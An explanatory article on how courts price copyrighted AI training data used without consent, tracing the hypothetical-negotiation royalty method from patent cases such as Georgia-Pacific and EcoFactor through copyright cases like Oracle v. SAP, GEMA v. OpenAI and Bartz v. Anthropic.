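# Pricing AI Training Data Used Without Consent: The Hypothetical Negotiation Method

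## How patent courts price a use that nobody agreed to

AI labs trained their large models on enormous collections of text, images, music and code. Novelists, newspapers, photographers, record companies and forum users hold the copyright in much of that material, and the labs mostly copied it without asking them. Some owners have since signed licences with a lab or sued one, but the great majority have done neither.

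Courts are still deciding whether the labs needed permission. If they did, or if they ought to pay anyway, someone has to decide how much, and there was no sale to set a price. Patent judges have faced this problem for more than a century, because patent owners regularly discover rivals using their inventions without a licence. US courts usually solve it with a hypothetical negotiation, in which the court imagines a willing owner and a willing user bargaining just before the unauthorised use began, and infers a price from that bargain. Copyright courts have their own version, and part of the dispute over training data is whether either version fits.

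### The imagined bargain

The US patent statute entitles an owner who proves infringement to at least a reasonable royalty, which is a fee for use, charged per unit or as a lump sum. Owners who can show that the infringer took their customers may claim lost profits instead. Many cannot show this, and Congress ended patent owners' right to claim the infringer's own profits in 1946, so a reasonable royalty is often the only compensation available.

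Courts set the hypothetical negotiation just before the first infringing use. At that point the user has not built a factory around the invention and can still choose another design, so the owner can charge little more than what the invention adds. A year later, the owner could also charge for what it would cost the user to replace the production line. Economists call that extra charge hold-up, and the early date is meant to keep it out of the price.

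The hypothetical negotiation assumes that both parties were willing to make a deal. In reality, they often were not. The owner may have refused to license anybody, and the user may have preferred to copy. The legal scholar Brian Love remarked in 2007 that the lawsuit itself proves the two could not reach an agreement. The Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all US patent appeals, quoted his remark in *Willis Electric Co., Ltd. v. Polygroup Ltd* (2026), a case about artificial Christmas trees. The court accepted that the negotiation is a fiction but continued to use it.

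In the hypothetical negotiation, the owner and user also know that the patent is valid and infringed, since the trial has settled both points before anyone calculates a royalty. Real licensees never have that certainty. A company that gives a patent an even chance of surviving in court will offer perhaps half of what it would pay for one it knew was valid, so real licence fees tend to be lower than the royalty from a hypothetical negotiation.

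Deciding what the parties know about the future is harder. Someone bargaining in 1955 cannot know the sales of 1957. Yet Cardozo (1933), in *Sinclair Rfg. Co. v. Jenkins Co*, writing for the Supreme Court in a dispute over a broken promise to hand over a patent application, allowed later experience as evidence of value. He reasoned that once years have passed, experience can correct an uncertain forecast, and he called it "a book of wisdom that courts may not neglect". But a price that takes account of the sales of 1957 is not quite the price of a 1955 bargain. Judges mostly handle this conflict by using later events to check whether a forecast made at the imagined date would have been sensible.

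### Georgia-Pacific and the plywood panels

The method took its modern form in a case about plywood. United States Plywood sold about $6 million a year of Weldtex, a decorative wall panel with grooves cut into its face, and had a settled policy of keeping rivals out. Georgia-Pacific began making a copy in February 1955, although its lawyer had warned that this would certainly lead to an expensive lawsuit. In March it delivered a sample to U.S. Plywood's manager in Newark. Georgia-Pacific then sued first, asking a judge to declare U.S. Plywood's three patents invalid. It won at trial but lost on appeal over one of the three in 1958, by which time it had sold nearly 16 million square feet of the copy.

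The argument about money took another thirteen years. A special master, a court-appointed official who works out accounts, awarded U.S. Plywood all of Georgia-Pacific's profits, $685,837. Judge William Herlands threw out that award as the wrong measure under the statute and held hearings on a reasonable royalty, but he died in August 1969 with his opinion nearly finished. With both sides' consent, Tenney (1970) adopted the draft, with small changes, as the opinion in *Georgia-Pacific Corp. v. United States Plywood Corp*.

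Both companies accepted the same legal test, but Georgia-Pacific calculated a royalty of $1.50 to $3 per thousand square feet and U.S. Plywood calculated at least $50. Tenney set the hypothetical negotiation in February 1955 and considered what each company could have expected at that time. Weldtex had little competition, as Georgia-Pacific's own attorney had written in 1953, demand showed no sign of falling, and a licence would have given U.S. Plywood a direct competitor. U.S. Plywood earned $48.64 per thousand square feet. Georgia-Pacific could have expected about the same, or slightly more counting the other products that panel buyers would also buy. Imported panels became serious competition around 1957, but Tenney gave more weight to the outlook in early 1955. He set the royalty at $50 per thousand square feet, for a total of $800,000.

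Georgia-Pacific challenged nearly every finding on appeal. Feinberg (1971), in *Georgia-Pacific Corporation v. U. S. Plywood-Champion Papers Inc*, rejected nearly all of these challenges but found one real error. Both sides accepted that a reasonable royalty must leave the licensee a reasonable profit. Tenney had found that Georgia-Pacific could expect to make $50 per thousand square feet, but he set the royalty at the same $50, leaving the company no profit.

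Feinberg recalculated the royalty. Georgia-Pacific made a little over 9 per cent on its sales overall, so he reasoned that it would have wanted about that much from grooved plywood. Its panels sold for $159.41 per thousand square feet, and 9 per cent of that is $14.35. Subtracting $14.35 from the expected profit of $50 left a royalty of $35.65, or $570,000 in all. Feinberg conceded that nobody could be sure what the companies would have agreed to, but he took some comfort from a cruder check. U.S. Plywood's witnesses had held out for at least $50, and there was slight evidence that Georgia-Pacific might have paid half its expected profit, or $25, which puts the midpoint at $37.50.

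### The fifteen factors

Tenney drew on earlier cases to list fifteen kinds of evidence that bear on a reasonable royalty. Later courts cared more about this list, which lawyers now call the Georgia-Pacific factors, than about the arithmetic.

Some factors are prices from real deals: what the owner has charged others for the same patent (factor 1), what the user pays for similar patents (2), and the share of profit or price that is customary in the trade (12). Where such prices exist, they usually dominate the argument, but they mattered little in the plywood case. Tenney set aside U.S. Plywood's licences to other mills because the circumstances were so different, and he found no meaningful pattern of royalties in the industry.

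Other factors bear on what the owner gives up by licensing: the scope of the licence and any limits on territory or customers (3), the owner's policy of refusing licences (4), whether owner and user compete (5), and how long the patent has left to run (7). Nearly all of these pushed up the price of a Weldtex licence. Georgia-Pacific argued that a patent with only four years left was worth little. Tenney answered that the investment was modest and the product was already proven.

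Other factors concern the invention's market value: the product's profits and popularity (8), the invention's advantages over older ways of getting the same result (9), its character and its benefits to those who have used it (10), how heavily the infringer used it (11), and how much it helps sell other goods (6). Factor 9 brings in the next-best alternative, which is what the user would have done without the licence. This alternative limits the price because a sensible buyer would not pay more for a patent than it would cost to do without it.

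Factor 13 is the share of the profit credited to the invention, as opposed to unpatented parts, the manufacturing process, business risk or the infringer's own improvements. Courts have since developed a separate body of law on it. The last two factors are expert opinion (14) and the hypothetical negotiation itself (15). It is odd that Tenney listed the negotiation as a factor, because the other fourteen are evidence about it.

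Tenney offered the list as some of the factors that seemed pertinent, and warned that no formula could rank them or convert them into a dollar amount. Ten years later an appeals court, in *Trio Process Corporation v. L Goldstein's Sons Inc*, called the list "exhaustive". The Federal Circuit still relies on the list and repeats his warning.

### Separating the invention from the product

A patent often covers one part of a product that has hundreds. Apportionment separates the value of the protected part from the value of everything else. Merrill and Schwerin's *Federal Circuit Affirms $42 Million Damages Award Where Expert Sufficiently Apportioned Damages* cites *Garretson v. Clark*, an 1884 Supreme Court case about a patent on an improvement to a mop head. The patent's owner offered no evidence separating the value of the improvement from that of the rest of the mop, and received only nominal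 damages.

Modern products make the problem much worse. In *LaserDynamics v. Quanta* (2012), the patent covered a way for a disc drive to identify the type of disc in it, and the owner's expert asked for 2 per cent of the price of complete laptops. The Federal Circuit rejected this, holding that a royalty rate should normally apply to no more than the price of the smallest saleable unit that contains the invention, here the drive, unless the patented feature is what makes people buy the whole product.

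Patent owners then argued that they didn't have to apportion any further than the smallest saleable unit. Two years later, in *VirnetX v. Cisco*, the same court rejected that argument and overturned a $368 million award against Apple, partly on that ground. If the smallest saleable unit is a phone with many features, the expert must still separate the value of the patented feature from the value of the others.

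Willis Electric v. Polygroup is a recent example of apportionment that survived appeal. Willis's patent covered a connector that joins the trunk sections of a pre-lit Christmas tree mechanically and electrically in one step, at any rotation. Willis's expert, Michele Riley, compared profits with and without the connector. Willis made $24 on a tree with its one-plug design and $4 on a tree without it, a difference of $20. Polygroup, the infringer, made $4.30 more on its trees with the connector than on those without. Riley concluded that the two companies would have bargained within the range of $4.30 to $20 per tree. Polygroup objected that some of the $20 came from things the patent did not cover, and the Federal Circuit left that dispute to the jury. The court also said that an expert need not subtract the full value of every conventional component, because an ordinary component can become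 more valuable in combination with an invention, which favours patent owners.

For decades experts also used the 25 per cent rule, which assumed that a licensee would pay a quarter of its expected profit whatever the invention was. The patent in *Uniloc v. Microsoft* covered a way of checking that a copy of a program was genuine. Uniloc's expert started from an internal Microsoft document that valued a product key at $10 or more, took a quarter of the $10, and multiplied $2.50 by some 226 million copies of Windows and Office to reach about $565 million. The jury awarded $388 million. In 2011 the Federal Circuit rejected the rule altogether, because a fixed fraction has no connection to the particular patent, parties or market.

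### Real licences as evidence

Without the shortcut, litigants rely more on comparable licences, which are real agreements for similar rights. The technology and economic circumstances have to be similar, and an expert must adjust for any differences. For example, a lump sum leaves the licensee with the risk of poor sales, while a per-unit royalty varies with sales. A settlement pays for an end to the lawsuit as well as the right to use the patent, and a portfolio licence includes patents that are not at issue in the case.

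*EcoFactor v. Google*, which the full Federal Circuit decided in May 2025, involved all three. EcoFactor owns a patent on operating smart thermostats over a network and sued Google over its Nest thermostats. Before trial, it had settled with three other manufacturers, Daikin, Schneider and Johnson Controls, each of which paid a lump sum to license EcoFactor's whole portfolio. Each agreement opened with a recital that EcoFactor believed the sum reflected a reasonable royalty of a certain amount per unit, which the published opinion redacts as $X. EcoFactor's expert, David Kennedy, told the jury that the three companies had agreed to $X per unit and that Google should pay the same. The jury awarded $20,019,300, less than Kennedy had proposed.

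A three-judge panel upheld the award in 2024, but the full court reheard the damages question, reversed by eight votes to two and ordered a new trial on damages. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Ledahl, Fenster and colleagues, 2025), EcoFactor's request for the Supreme Court to take the case, reprints the opinion. In it, Chief Judge Kimberly Moore noted that the agreements' recitals recorded only what EcoFactor believed, and that Schneider had added a line denying that it agreed. In the payment clauses, Daikin and Schneider had accepted that the sum "is not based upon sales and does not reflect or constitute a royalty". Kennedy also relied on the word of EcoFactor's chief executive, who had never seen the three companies' sales figures and so could not have known whether $X times sales equaled the lump sums.

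Moore still treated the licences as good evidence of what EcoFactor, as a willing owner, would have accepted. But a bargain also depends on what a willing user would have paid, and the licences were no evidence of that.

*Brief of Amici Curiae 14 Patent and Evidence Law Professors* (Lemley, Malone, Srejovic et al., 2025) had backed Google. The two dissenters thought the majority was deciding facts that belonged to the jury, and Judge Leonard Stark feared that trial judges would now confine experts to undisputed facts. Ledahl and colleagues made the same complaint and pointed to correspondence in which a licensee said it was "applying the rates". Moore answered that Kennedy had not relied on that correspondence. Dennis Crouch, a law professor who edits the patent blog Patently-O, saw a significant tightening and noted that the majority had turned what many would have called a factual dispute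 into a question of contract interpretation for judges (Crouch, 2025). The law firm Haug Partners pointed to a narrower reading, citing judges' remarks that the ruling governs only testimony undoubtedly contrary to a critical fact on which the expert relies.

Later panels applied *EcoFactor* more broadly. In July 2025, one panel vacated a $14 million award in *Jiaxing v. CH Lighting* and told the trial judge to test the expert's handling of portfolio licences against *EcoFactor*. *Federal Circuit Extends EcoFactor Framework to Patent Damages Apportionment in Jiaxing Decision* (Crouch, 2025) calls this the ruling's first significant application. In October, the Federal Circuit upheld a trial judge's decision to cut a $10 million jury award to one dollar in *Rex Medical v. Intuitive Surgical* (Patently-O, 2025). White & Case's *Federal Circuit says where expert evidence is insufficient* attributes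 the result to the patent owner's expert, who had used a lump-sum licence to a bundle of patents without dividing the sum between the patent in suit and the others. Rex unsuccessfully argued on appeal that its patent must be worth something, according to the law firm Fish & Richardson.

Today an owner who proves infringement but brings poor evidence of price can be awarded only a dollar, which fits poorly with the origins of the method. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1933 that courts estimate a royalty so that a wronged patentee does not go away "with empty hands", and Feinberg quoted the passage in the plywood appeal.

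In February 2026, *Willis* relaxed the court's scrutiny somewhat. The panel, in another opinion by Moore, upheld a $42.5 million verdict (Bloomberg Law, *Court Upholds $42.5 Million Fake Christmas-Tree Patent Verdict*, 2026). Riley's second method, based on licences for related technology, had given her $2 to $5 a tree. The judges held that disputes over how comparable such licences are generally go to the weight of the evidence, which is for jurors to decide (IP Update, *Tree-mendous award*, 2026). Crouch (2026) read the decision as a sign that the court's scrutiny has a limit. Under the working rule that results from these cases, an expert may exercise judgement about how alike two deals are, but may not misstate what the parties to a licence agreed and must split the price of a bundle.

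### The bargaining formula

Economists compress the whole exercise into one line:

price = m + b(M − m)

Here m is the least the owner would accept, M is the most the user would pay, and b is the owner's share of the gain from making a deal, between 0 and 1. If M is larger than m, both sides gain from any price in between, and the total gain is M − m. The owner receives m plus a fraction b of that gain.

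The formula follows from a result in bargaining theory that goes back to John Nash. The parties settle on the price p that maximizes (p − m)^b × (M − p)^(1 − b), where each side's gain is weighted by its bargaining power. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives b/(p − m) = (1 − b)/(M − p), and solving for p gives the formula.

For example, a company might sell one million devices with a patented feature that makes each one worth $2 more than the next-best design would. The company would pay up to $2 a device, so M = 2. The patent owner makes no devices and loses nothing by licensing, so m = 0. If the two have equal bargaining power, b = 0.5 and the royalty is $1 a device, or $1 million. If the talks instead take place after production has started, when switching designs would cost a further $3 a device, M rises to 5 and the royalty to $2.50 a device. The extra $1.50 is hold-up,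 because it comes from the cost of switching and not from any improvement in the feature.

Most of the Georgia-Pacific factors fit somewhere in this line. What the owner gives up goes into m, and the invention's advantages and profits go into M. Comparable licences are direct but noisy evidence of the price itself. Very few of the factors help with b. Tenney mentioned "relative bargaining strength" without suggesting how to measure it, yet moving b from 0.25 to 0.75 in the example above triples the award. VirnetX's expert cited Nash to support an even split of the extra profit. The Federal Circuit rejected that too, because nobody had shown that the conditions of Nash's theorem held for these parties, and so the 50 per cent was no better founded than the old 25 per cent.

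In the plywood case, Feinberg's $35.65 was M, the most that Georgia-Pacific would have paid while keeping its usual margin, so U.S. Plywood received the entire gain from the license, if there was any. U.S. Plywood had claimed, as Tenney recorded, that it would have made 80 per cent of Georgia-Pacific's sales itself. It never proved this, but if it was right, each thousand square feet that it licensed would have cost it 80 per cent of $48.64, or about $38.90, before counting lost sales of other goods. Then m, the least it would have accepted, was higher than M, and two rational companies would not have made a deal. Courts assume willingness so that they can set a price in cases like this one, but the formula cannot determine what that price should be.

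### What critics object to

One long-standing criticism is that the evidence runs in a circle, which the law professor Jonathan Masur has argued at length. Courts look to licences when they set awards. Companies look to expected awards when they sign licences, since nobody pays much more for permission than a court would charge for doing without it. Suppose courts are awarding $1 million for a certain kind of patent and a user gives the owner an even chance of winning. Leaving legal costs aside, the user will settle for about $500,000. If the next court takes that licence at face value it awards $500,000, and the next settlement comes in at $250,000. If the court instead corrects for the assumption that the patent is valid, it doubles the fee and gets back to $1 million. This looks like confirmation, but it is only the number that courts started with. Had they started at $4 million, the licences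 would have confirmed that as well, up to the point where users would rather drop the invention. (Copyright's circularity objection is a different argument, about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm at all.)

Patent owners can also write license terms for use in later trials. It is hard to see what Daikin or Johnson Controls gained from EcoFactor's recital of $X, but a patentee with more defendants to sue has an obvious use for it. Refusing to treat such recitals as agreed prices, as Moore did, addresses the crudest version of the problem, but not a price that both sides sincerely agreed to while influenced by an inflated award.

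In *The Broken Balance*, William Lee and Mark Lemley criticise "built-in apportionment", the argument that an expert who starts from a comparable licence need not separate out the invention's value because the parties did so when they set the licence's price. That is sometimes true, but not if the licence covered forty patents and also settled a dispute. Lee and Lemley blame judges for letting juries hear such testimony. *Damages Done*, a reply in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, finds their criticism persuasive. The decisions in *Jiaxing* and *Rex Medical* have since addressed much of it.

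The complaint about the fifteen factors is older, and the recent decisions hardly address it. Tenney assigned the factors no weights, several overlap, and most can support a higher or lower price depending on who is arguing. The plywood companies agreed on the law, yet the prices they proposed differed by at least a factor of sixteen. Daralyn Durie and Lemley proposed in 2010 that courts ask three questions instead: what the invention added to what existed before, what other inputs contributed to that gain and how much they mattered, and whether the market has settled on a different price.

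Defenders reply that the task is inherently imprecise. Hand compared it to putting a figure on pain in an injury case, which juries do regularly. Morrison Foerster (2026) argues that some judgement is unavoidable because experts have to piece a royalty together from licences that other people negotiated in other circumstances. This defence is reasonable, but it is strongest where profits on products with and without the feature, or a few close licences, confine the answer to a narrow range. In *Willis* the range was wide. Riley's two methods together gave $2 to $20 a tree, and she used the Georgia-Pacific factors to settle on $5. On the same sales, a $2 rate would have produced two-fifths of that royalty, and a $20 rate four times as much.

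## What copyright law already borrows from the method

US patent law entitles every owner who proves infringement to a reasonable royalty. The US Copyright Act has no general rule of that kind, but judges have created something similar. They treat the fee that an infringer should have paid as money the owner lost, and they estimate it with a hypothetical negotiation. Lawyers call the result a hypothetical licence fee. Copyright owners can also seek remedies that patent owners don't have, and people who sue AI labs in the US have mostly preferred one of those.

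### What a US copyright owner can claim

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024), an owner who proves infringement can claim actual damages, meaning the owner's losses from the infringement, plus any profits the infringer made from it that aren't already counted in those damages. The owner can instead choose statutory damages, a sum per work that the court sets within fixed limits, without proving loss or profit. The owner can make this choice any time before final judgment.

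Copyright owners can still claim the infringer's profits, but patent owners no longer can. The terms look generous to the copyright owner, who has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer then has to prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from something other than the copied work. In a patent case, the owner has to prove apportionment.

Statutory damages ordinarily run from $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 if the owner proves wilful infringement, and as little as $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to suspect infringement. The limits apply to each work, however many times it is copied, so a lab that downloads a novel, stores it on four servers and trains five models on it faces one award. All the parts of a compilation count as one work, so a whole magazine issue may bring only one award.

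Statutory damages also depend on registration with the US Copyright Office. Under 17 U.S.C. 412, an owner can't recover them or attorney's fees if the infringement of a published work began before the owner registered it, unless the owner registered within three months of first publication. Large publishers routinely register their novels, but photographers often don't register their work, and people who write forum posts almost never do. Owners who haven't registered in time have to prove a loss or trace the infringer's profits to the infringement.

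### A fifty-dollar licence

On Davis made jewellery that people wear over their eyes like glasses, with perforated metal discs in place of lenses. In 1996 the clothing chain the Gap, without asking Davis, ran an advertisement in magazines and on buses that showed seven young people, with the one at the centre wearing his jewellery. Davis did not register the design until May 1997, too late to claim statutory damages. He sued for $2.5 million in unpaid licence fees, a share of the Gap's profits and $10 million in punitive damages. The trial judge dismissed the whole claim.

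In *On Davis v. The Gap, Inc.* (2001), Judge Pierre Leval of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed that Davis's claim to profits had failed. Davis had offered as evidence the parent company's sales for the quarter, $1.668 billion, which included other chains and the Gap's own underwear and cosmetics. Leval read "gross revenue" in the statute as revenue reasonably related to the infringement. If a publisher puts a stolen poem in an anthology, he explained, the poet has to show what the anthology earned, and the publisher's income from cookbooks is irrelevant.

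The claim for a licence fee was harder to decide, because Davis had not proved that he lost a single sale. Leval admitted that neither answer was entirely satisfactory. Rejecting the claim would let the Gap keep what it took without paying, while allowing it would leave Davis better off than if the Gap had never used his work. He allowed it, comparing the Gap to a man who jumps a subway turnstile and leaves the transit system short one fare, even though the train would have run anyway and the seat was empty.

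Leval set two limits on the fee. It must be the fair market value, whatever the owner claims he would have charged, and it must be the value of the use the infringer actually made. A school that puts Mickey Mouse in a play with $3 tickets does not owe what Disney charges for a commercial production. Davis's only evidence of an actual price was that *Vibe* magazine had once paid him $50 for a photograph of the musician Sun Ra wearing one of Davis's pieces. Leval held that a jury could find from this evidence that the licence was worth at least $50, and more if the Gap's advertisement had reached more people than *Vibe*.

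In reaching this result, Leval rejected the view of *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, that the imagined purchase was "the most transparent of fictions". The treatise argued that a competitor who steals would never have paid, so the owner would have had no fee to lose. It suggested that Congress may have meant to leave unregistered owners with nothing, to encourage them to register. Leval replied that the infringer's willingness to deal does not matter, because the bargain is only a tool for measuring the value of what he took. Nimmer (2019), by the treatise's co-author, continues the argument, describing the hypothetical royalty as a fourth remedy that courts have added to the ones Congress enacted. Nimmer has a point about the wording of the statute, since actual damages must be losses suffered "as a result of the infringement". Leval's answer also assumes that the owner had a right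 to charge for the use. He could assume this in Davis's case because he had rejected the Gap's fair use defence, but AI labs dispute that owners have such a right.

The fee works differently from a patent royalty. Mondaq's *The Relevance of Reasonable Royalties to Copyright Infringement* quotes an earlier appeals court's explanation in *Deltak* that patent courts turn to a royalty when the owner cannot prove damages or profits, whereas in copyright the value of the use is itself a form of actual damage. The copyright owner therefore has no guaranteed minimum and has to prove that the licence had a market value and roughly what that value was.

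### Prices from before the dispute

The easiest way to prove a market value is with a price quoted before the infringement. The watchmaker Timex paid a small film company, Polar Bear, $25,000 to sponsor a kayaking film and received a one-year licence to use it in promotions. Polar Bear then quoted $37,500 to make a promotional tape from the footage. Timex declined and made its own tape, a third of which came from the film, then played it at trade shows for years. A jury awarded $315,000 in actual damages, including $115,000 in licence fees, and another $2.1 million in profits.

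In *Polar Bear Productions Inc v. Timex Corporation* (2004), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the licence fees. Timex complained that Polar Bear had never charged the rate its expert used. The judges answered that Timex was in "no better position to haggle" than an ordinary thief, and that nothing suggested Polar Bear had inflated a quote it gave before the infringement began.

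The court overturned the profits award. Polar Bear's expert had attributed to the footage a quarter to a half of the money Timex made by raising the price of its Expedition watches over four years. But ordinary buyers had never seen the trade-show tape, and Polar Bear had no evidence that it influenced what they bought. The court held that a copyright owner must show some causal link between the copying and the revenue before the infringer has to apportion that revenue. By Polar Bear's own figures, the claims with such a link came to no more than about $333,000.

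Even with plenty of prices from before the dispute, a judge has to decide which one fits. Chase Jarvis, a sports photographer, supplied thousands of slides to K2, a maker of skis and other sporting goods, and K2 used some of them after its licences had run out. The trial judge had at least six indications of price. Jarvis's expert said $1,500 to $5,000 an image. A K2 executive said he would pay $5 to $20 for an image to use online and $500 to $750 for a high-quality one in print. K2 had earlier paid $10,000 for 2,516 images (about $4 each), $7,200 for another 1,210 (about $6 each) and $3,000 for a group of seven (about $430 each). The judge averaged Jarvis's own figures for print and halved the result for online use to reach $461 an image. With a few other uses added, the award for 58 images was $40,107, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in *Jarvis v. K2 Inc* (2007).

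K2 paid a hundred times more per image for seven pictures than for 2,500. It presumably never meant to publish most of the bulk order, so the two prices were for different things. AI labs take works by the million, so if an owner cites a fee for a single work, the lab will reply that it would only have bought in bulk.

### Oracle v. SAP

Oracle and SAP both sell software that large companies use to run their business. Oracle bought one rival, PeopleSoft, for $11 billion in 2005 and another, Siebel, for $6 billion the next year. SAP responded with a campaign to win over the two companies' customers. As part of that campaign, it paid $10 million for TomorrowNow, a small firm founded by former PeopleSoft employees that maintained PeopleSoft's software for half of Oracle's price. An Oracle employee then noticed thousands of suspicious downloads, and Oracle concluded that TomorrowNow had illegally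 copied millions of files. SAP admitted liability shortly before trial, so the jury only had to decide the damages.

Oracle's expert imagined a negotiation just before the copying began and priced the licence at $1.656 billion. In November 2010 the jury awarded $1.3 billion, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. Hill, Kacedon and Paul (2012), in *Hypothetical License Fee for Copyright-Infringement Damages*, explain that she did so because there was no comparable licence, from Oracle or anyone else, and because clear evidence showed that the two companies would never have made a deal. She held that without such benchmarks Oracle could not recover a licence fee.

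The Ninth Circuit's *Oracle Corp. v. SAP AG* (2014), written by Judge William Fletcher, supports the result but takes a milder position on the law. SAP argued that an owner who would have refused a licence cannot have lost a licence fee. Fletcher accepted that Oracle would have refused, but rejected the argument because it would punish the owners who guard their work most carefully. He gave the example of a songwriter who never licenses her songs for advertising. If a fast-food chain uses one without asking, and other songwriters charge $200,000 for similar songs, she can recover on that basis despite her policy.

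Oracle struggled because it had no equivalent of the other songwriters. Fletcher described a fair price as lying between what the licence would cost the seller and what it would be worth to the buyer (m and M in the bargaining formula), and he found little solid evidence for either.

To estimate SAP's benefit from the copying, Oracle relied on an internal SAP slide projecting nearly $900 million in revenue over three years from PeopleSoft customers who switched. The slide covered the whole campaign, most of which may have been lawful, and Oracle had not worked out what part depended on the copying. SAP's staff had also labelled the underlying figures "Assumptions". Fletcher gave weight to the fact that SAP had paid only $10 million for TomorrowNow, the firm that was supposed to bring in this revenue, and that TomorrowNow had just 358 customers when it closed in 2008. Oracle's lawyers also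 argued from the size of the stolen data, which came to five terabytes, enough to circle the globe nine times in print. Fletcher replied that the quantity of data is very weak evidence of its value. Owners of training data will face the same objection if they argue from the number of words a lab copied.

The expert had estimated that Oracle would lose more than $1.3 billion, assuming that all 1,375 customers SAP hoped to win would leave Oracle. By Oracle's own evidence, its actual lost profits were at most $120.7 million. An Oracle executive called the $1.656 billion estimate conservative because it was only about a tenth of what Oracle had paid for the intellectual property. Fletcher answered that the price of buying a company is a poor guide to the price of limited use of some of its software for a few years.

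Fletcher compared this with awards his court had upheld. In one case, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had bought 3,663 licences for a program and installed it on 6,007 computers. The jury charged the department between $53 and $90 for each extra copy, and it had paid $85 for each licensed one. Fletcher wrote that a copyright owner does not strictly need benchmarks like these, but that without them or a history of similar licences, Oracle had faced an "uphill battle". He offered Oracle a choice between $356.7 million, covering its lost profits and SAP's gains, and a new trial at which it could not ask for a licence fee.

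The opinion leaves open whether a licence fee can reflect the cost of the infringer's next-best alternative, a question that matters a great deal in patent cases. Oracle wanted to count what SAP would have spent developing its own software, but the trial judge had refused. Fletcher did not need to decide the point, because he had already ruled out a licence fee at the second trial.

An author whose novel a lab copied in 2020 is in some ways closer to Oracle than to Jarvis. Hardly anyone was selling licences to train on novels then, so there was no quote, past deal or customary rate. Labs and publishers have since signed training deals that plaintiffs can cite, but a court would have to decide how much a 2024 price shows about what the parties would have agreed to in 2020.

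### The same idea in England and Germany

English judges developed a similar rule. In *Watson, Laidlaw*, a 1914 patent case, Lord Shaw gave the example of a man who takes another's idle horse from its stable, rides it and returns it unharmed. The rider owes a fee even though the owner has lost no earnings and the horse may be better for the exercise. Lawyers call this the user principle, and the award is now usually known as negotiating damages.

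The UK Supreme Court settled how far the principle goes in *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018). Karen Morris-Garner had sold her share of a business that supported young people, promised not to compete with it, and then competed with it. The lower courts allowed the company to claim what she would have paid for release from her promise. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports that the Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back for a judge to measure the company's actual financial loss. Lord Reed, who gave the leading judgment, distinguished such promises from rights that are valuable assets in themselves, such as land and intellectual property. Someone who uses such an asset without permission has taken something that has a price. Stewarts' *Negotiating damages*, a law firm's commentary, adds that courts should not award these damages merely because the real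 loss is hard to prove, and that their purpose is not to take away the defendant's gains.

In *Damages Without Loss*, the barrister Tahir Khan (2025) argues that the principle suits AI training because the copying has obvious commercial value, while few authors can show a lost sale. Stewarts reads *One Step* as basing the award on interference with a property right rather than on difficulty of proof. Copyright is a property right, so both reasons support applying the principle to training. Khan proposes that courts consider how many works a lab copied and how often, how much each contributed, what comparable licences cost and whether licensed datasets were available. He expects judges to settle on price bands or even a standard tariff.

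One of the cases he relies on, *Absolute Lofts v Artisan* from 2015, shows how small the result can be. A loft-conversion company had put a competitor's photographs on its website to advertise its own work. The judge looked at what stock-photo libraries charge for similar pictures and set the licence fee at £300. He then added £6,000 under a rule that lets English courts award an extra sum for flagrant infringement.

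Under German law, a copyright owner can choose to recover its actual loss, the infringer's profits or the fee for an imagined licence. The third option is called the licence analogy. The court asks what reasonable parties would have agreed, and the infringer cannot object that it would never have signed. In music cases, German courts often skip the imagined negotiation because GEMA, the society that licenses music on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers, has published tariffs for most uses.

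GEMA brought the first major German test of AI training. It sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT would reproduce lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters at length in answer to simple questions. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I largely ruled for GEMA. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim that falsely attributing altered lyrics had violated the songwriters' personality rights. The court did not set the amount of damages. An owner in GEMA's position normally needs the information first, because it must know how the other side used the work to calculate a licence fee or a share of profits.

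The ruling also affects what a German licence fee would pay for. According to the headnotes that Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, publishes with the judgment, Germany's exception for text and data mining covers the copies a developer makes while assembling a training dataset, but not the copies it makes in training the model. The court treated lyrics that can be extracted from a model as copies stored inside it. On this view, a lab owes nothing for assembling the dataset if the owner has not opted out, but it does owe something for what its model memorised and what the chatbot reproduces.

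The Munich decision is not final. Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which monitors media law for the Council of Europe, stresses that the decision covers only the nine lyrics. It adds that GEMA had sued Suno, a company whose AI generates music, and wanted separate licence fees for training, for the songs the system produces and for what users do with those songs. A US court awarding statutory damages would set one sum per work to cover all three.

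### Why training plaintiffs choose statutory damages

An author suing a lab in the US could ask for a hypothetical licence fee. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows the AI copyright cases, estimates a fee of about $3,000 for a book, based on the few training deals that existed in 2025. To get it, the author would need a licensing expert, who might easily charge more than that and could fail as Oracle's expert did.

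The lab's profits are even harder to recover. Many labs were losing money when the first suits began. Where there is revenue, *Polar Bear* requires some evidence that the infringement helped cause it, and it is difficult to show that one novel among millions of documents persuaded anyone to subscribe to a chatbot.

Statutory damages avoid these problems. The author needs only a timely registration and proof of infringement, and receives at least $750 per work unless the lab can show that it infringed innocently. The court can also order the lab to pay the author's legal fees. If thousands of authors sue together as a class, the minimum alone adds up to a very large sum. If a lab took its copies from pirate websites, the authors can also argue that it acted wilfully, and a finding of wilfulness raises the upper limit from $30,000 to $150,000 per work.

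The drawback for pricing training data is that the award doesn't depend on what the lab did with the work. The blog makes this point about *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the plaintiffs won on one kind of copying and lost on training. Since the statute allows one award per work, however many times the infringer copied it, winning on training too would not have changed the range of damages they could seek. A jury that heard about training might have chosen a different figure within the range, but the blog suggests it would probably have been lower, because training at least explains why the company wanted the books.

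### The Bartz settlement

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the lab that makes the chatbot Claude, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than 7 million pirated books and kept them in what it called a "central library", whether or not it would ever train on them. Alsup ruled that this was not fair use and scheduled a December trial to decide what Anthropic owed for the piracy.

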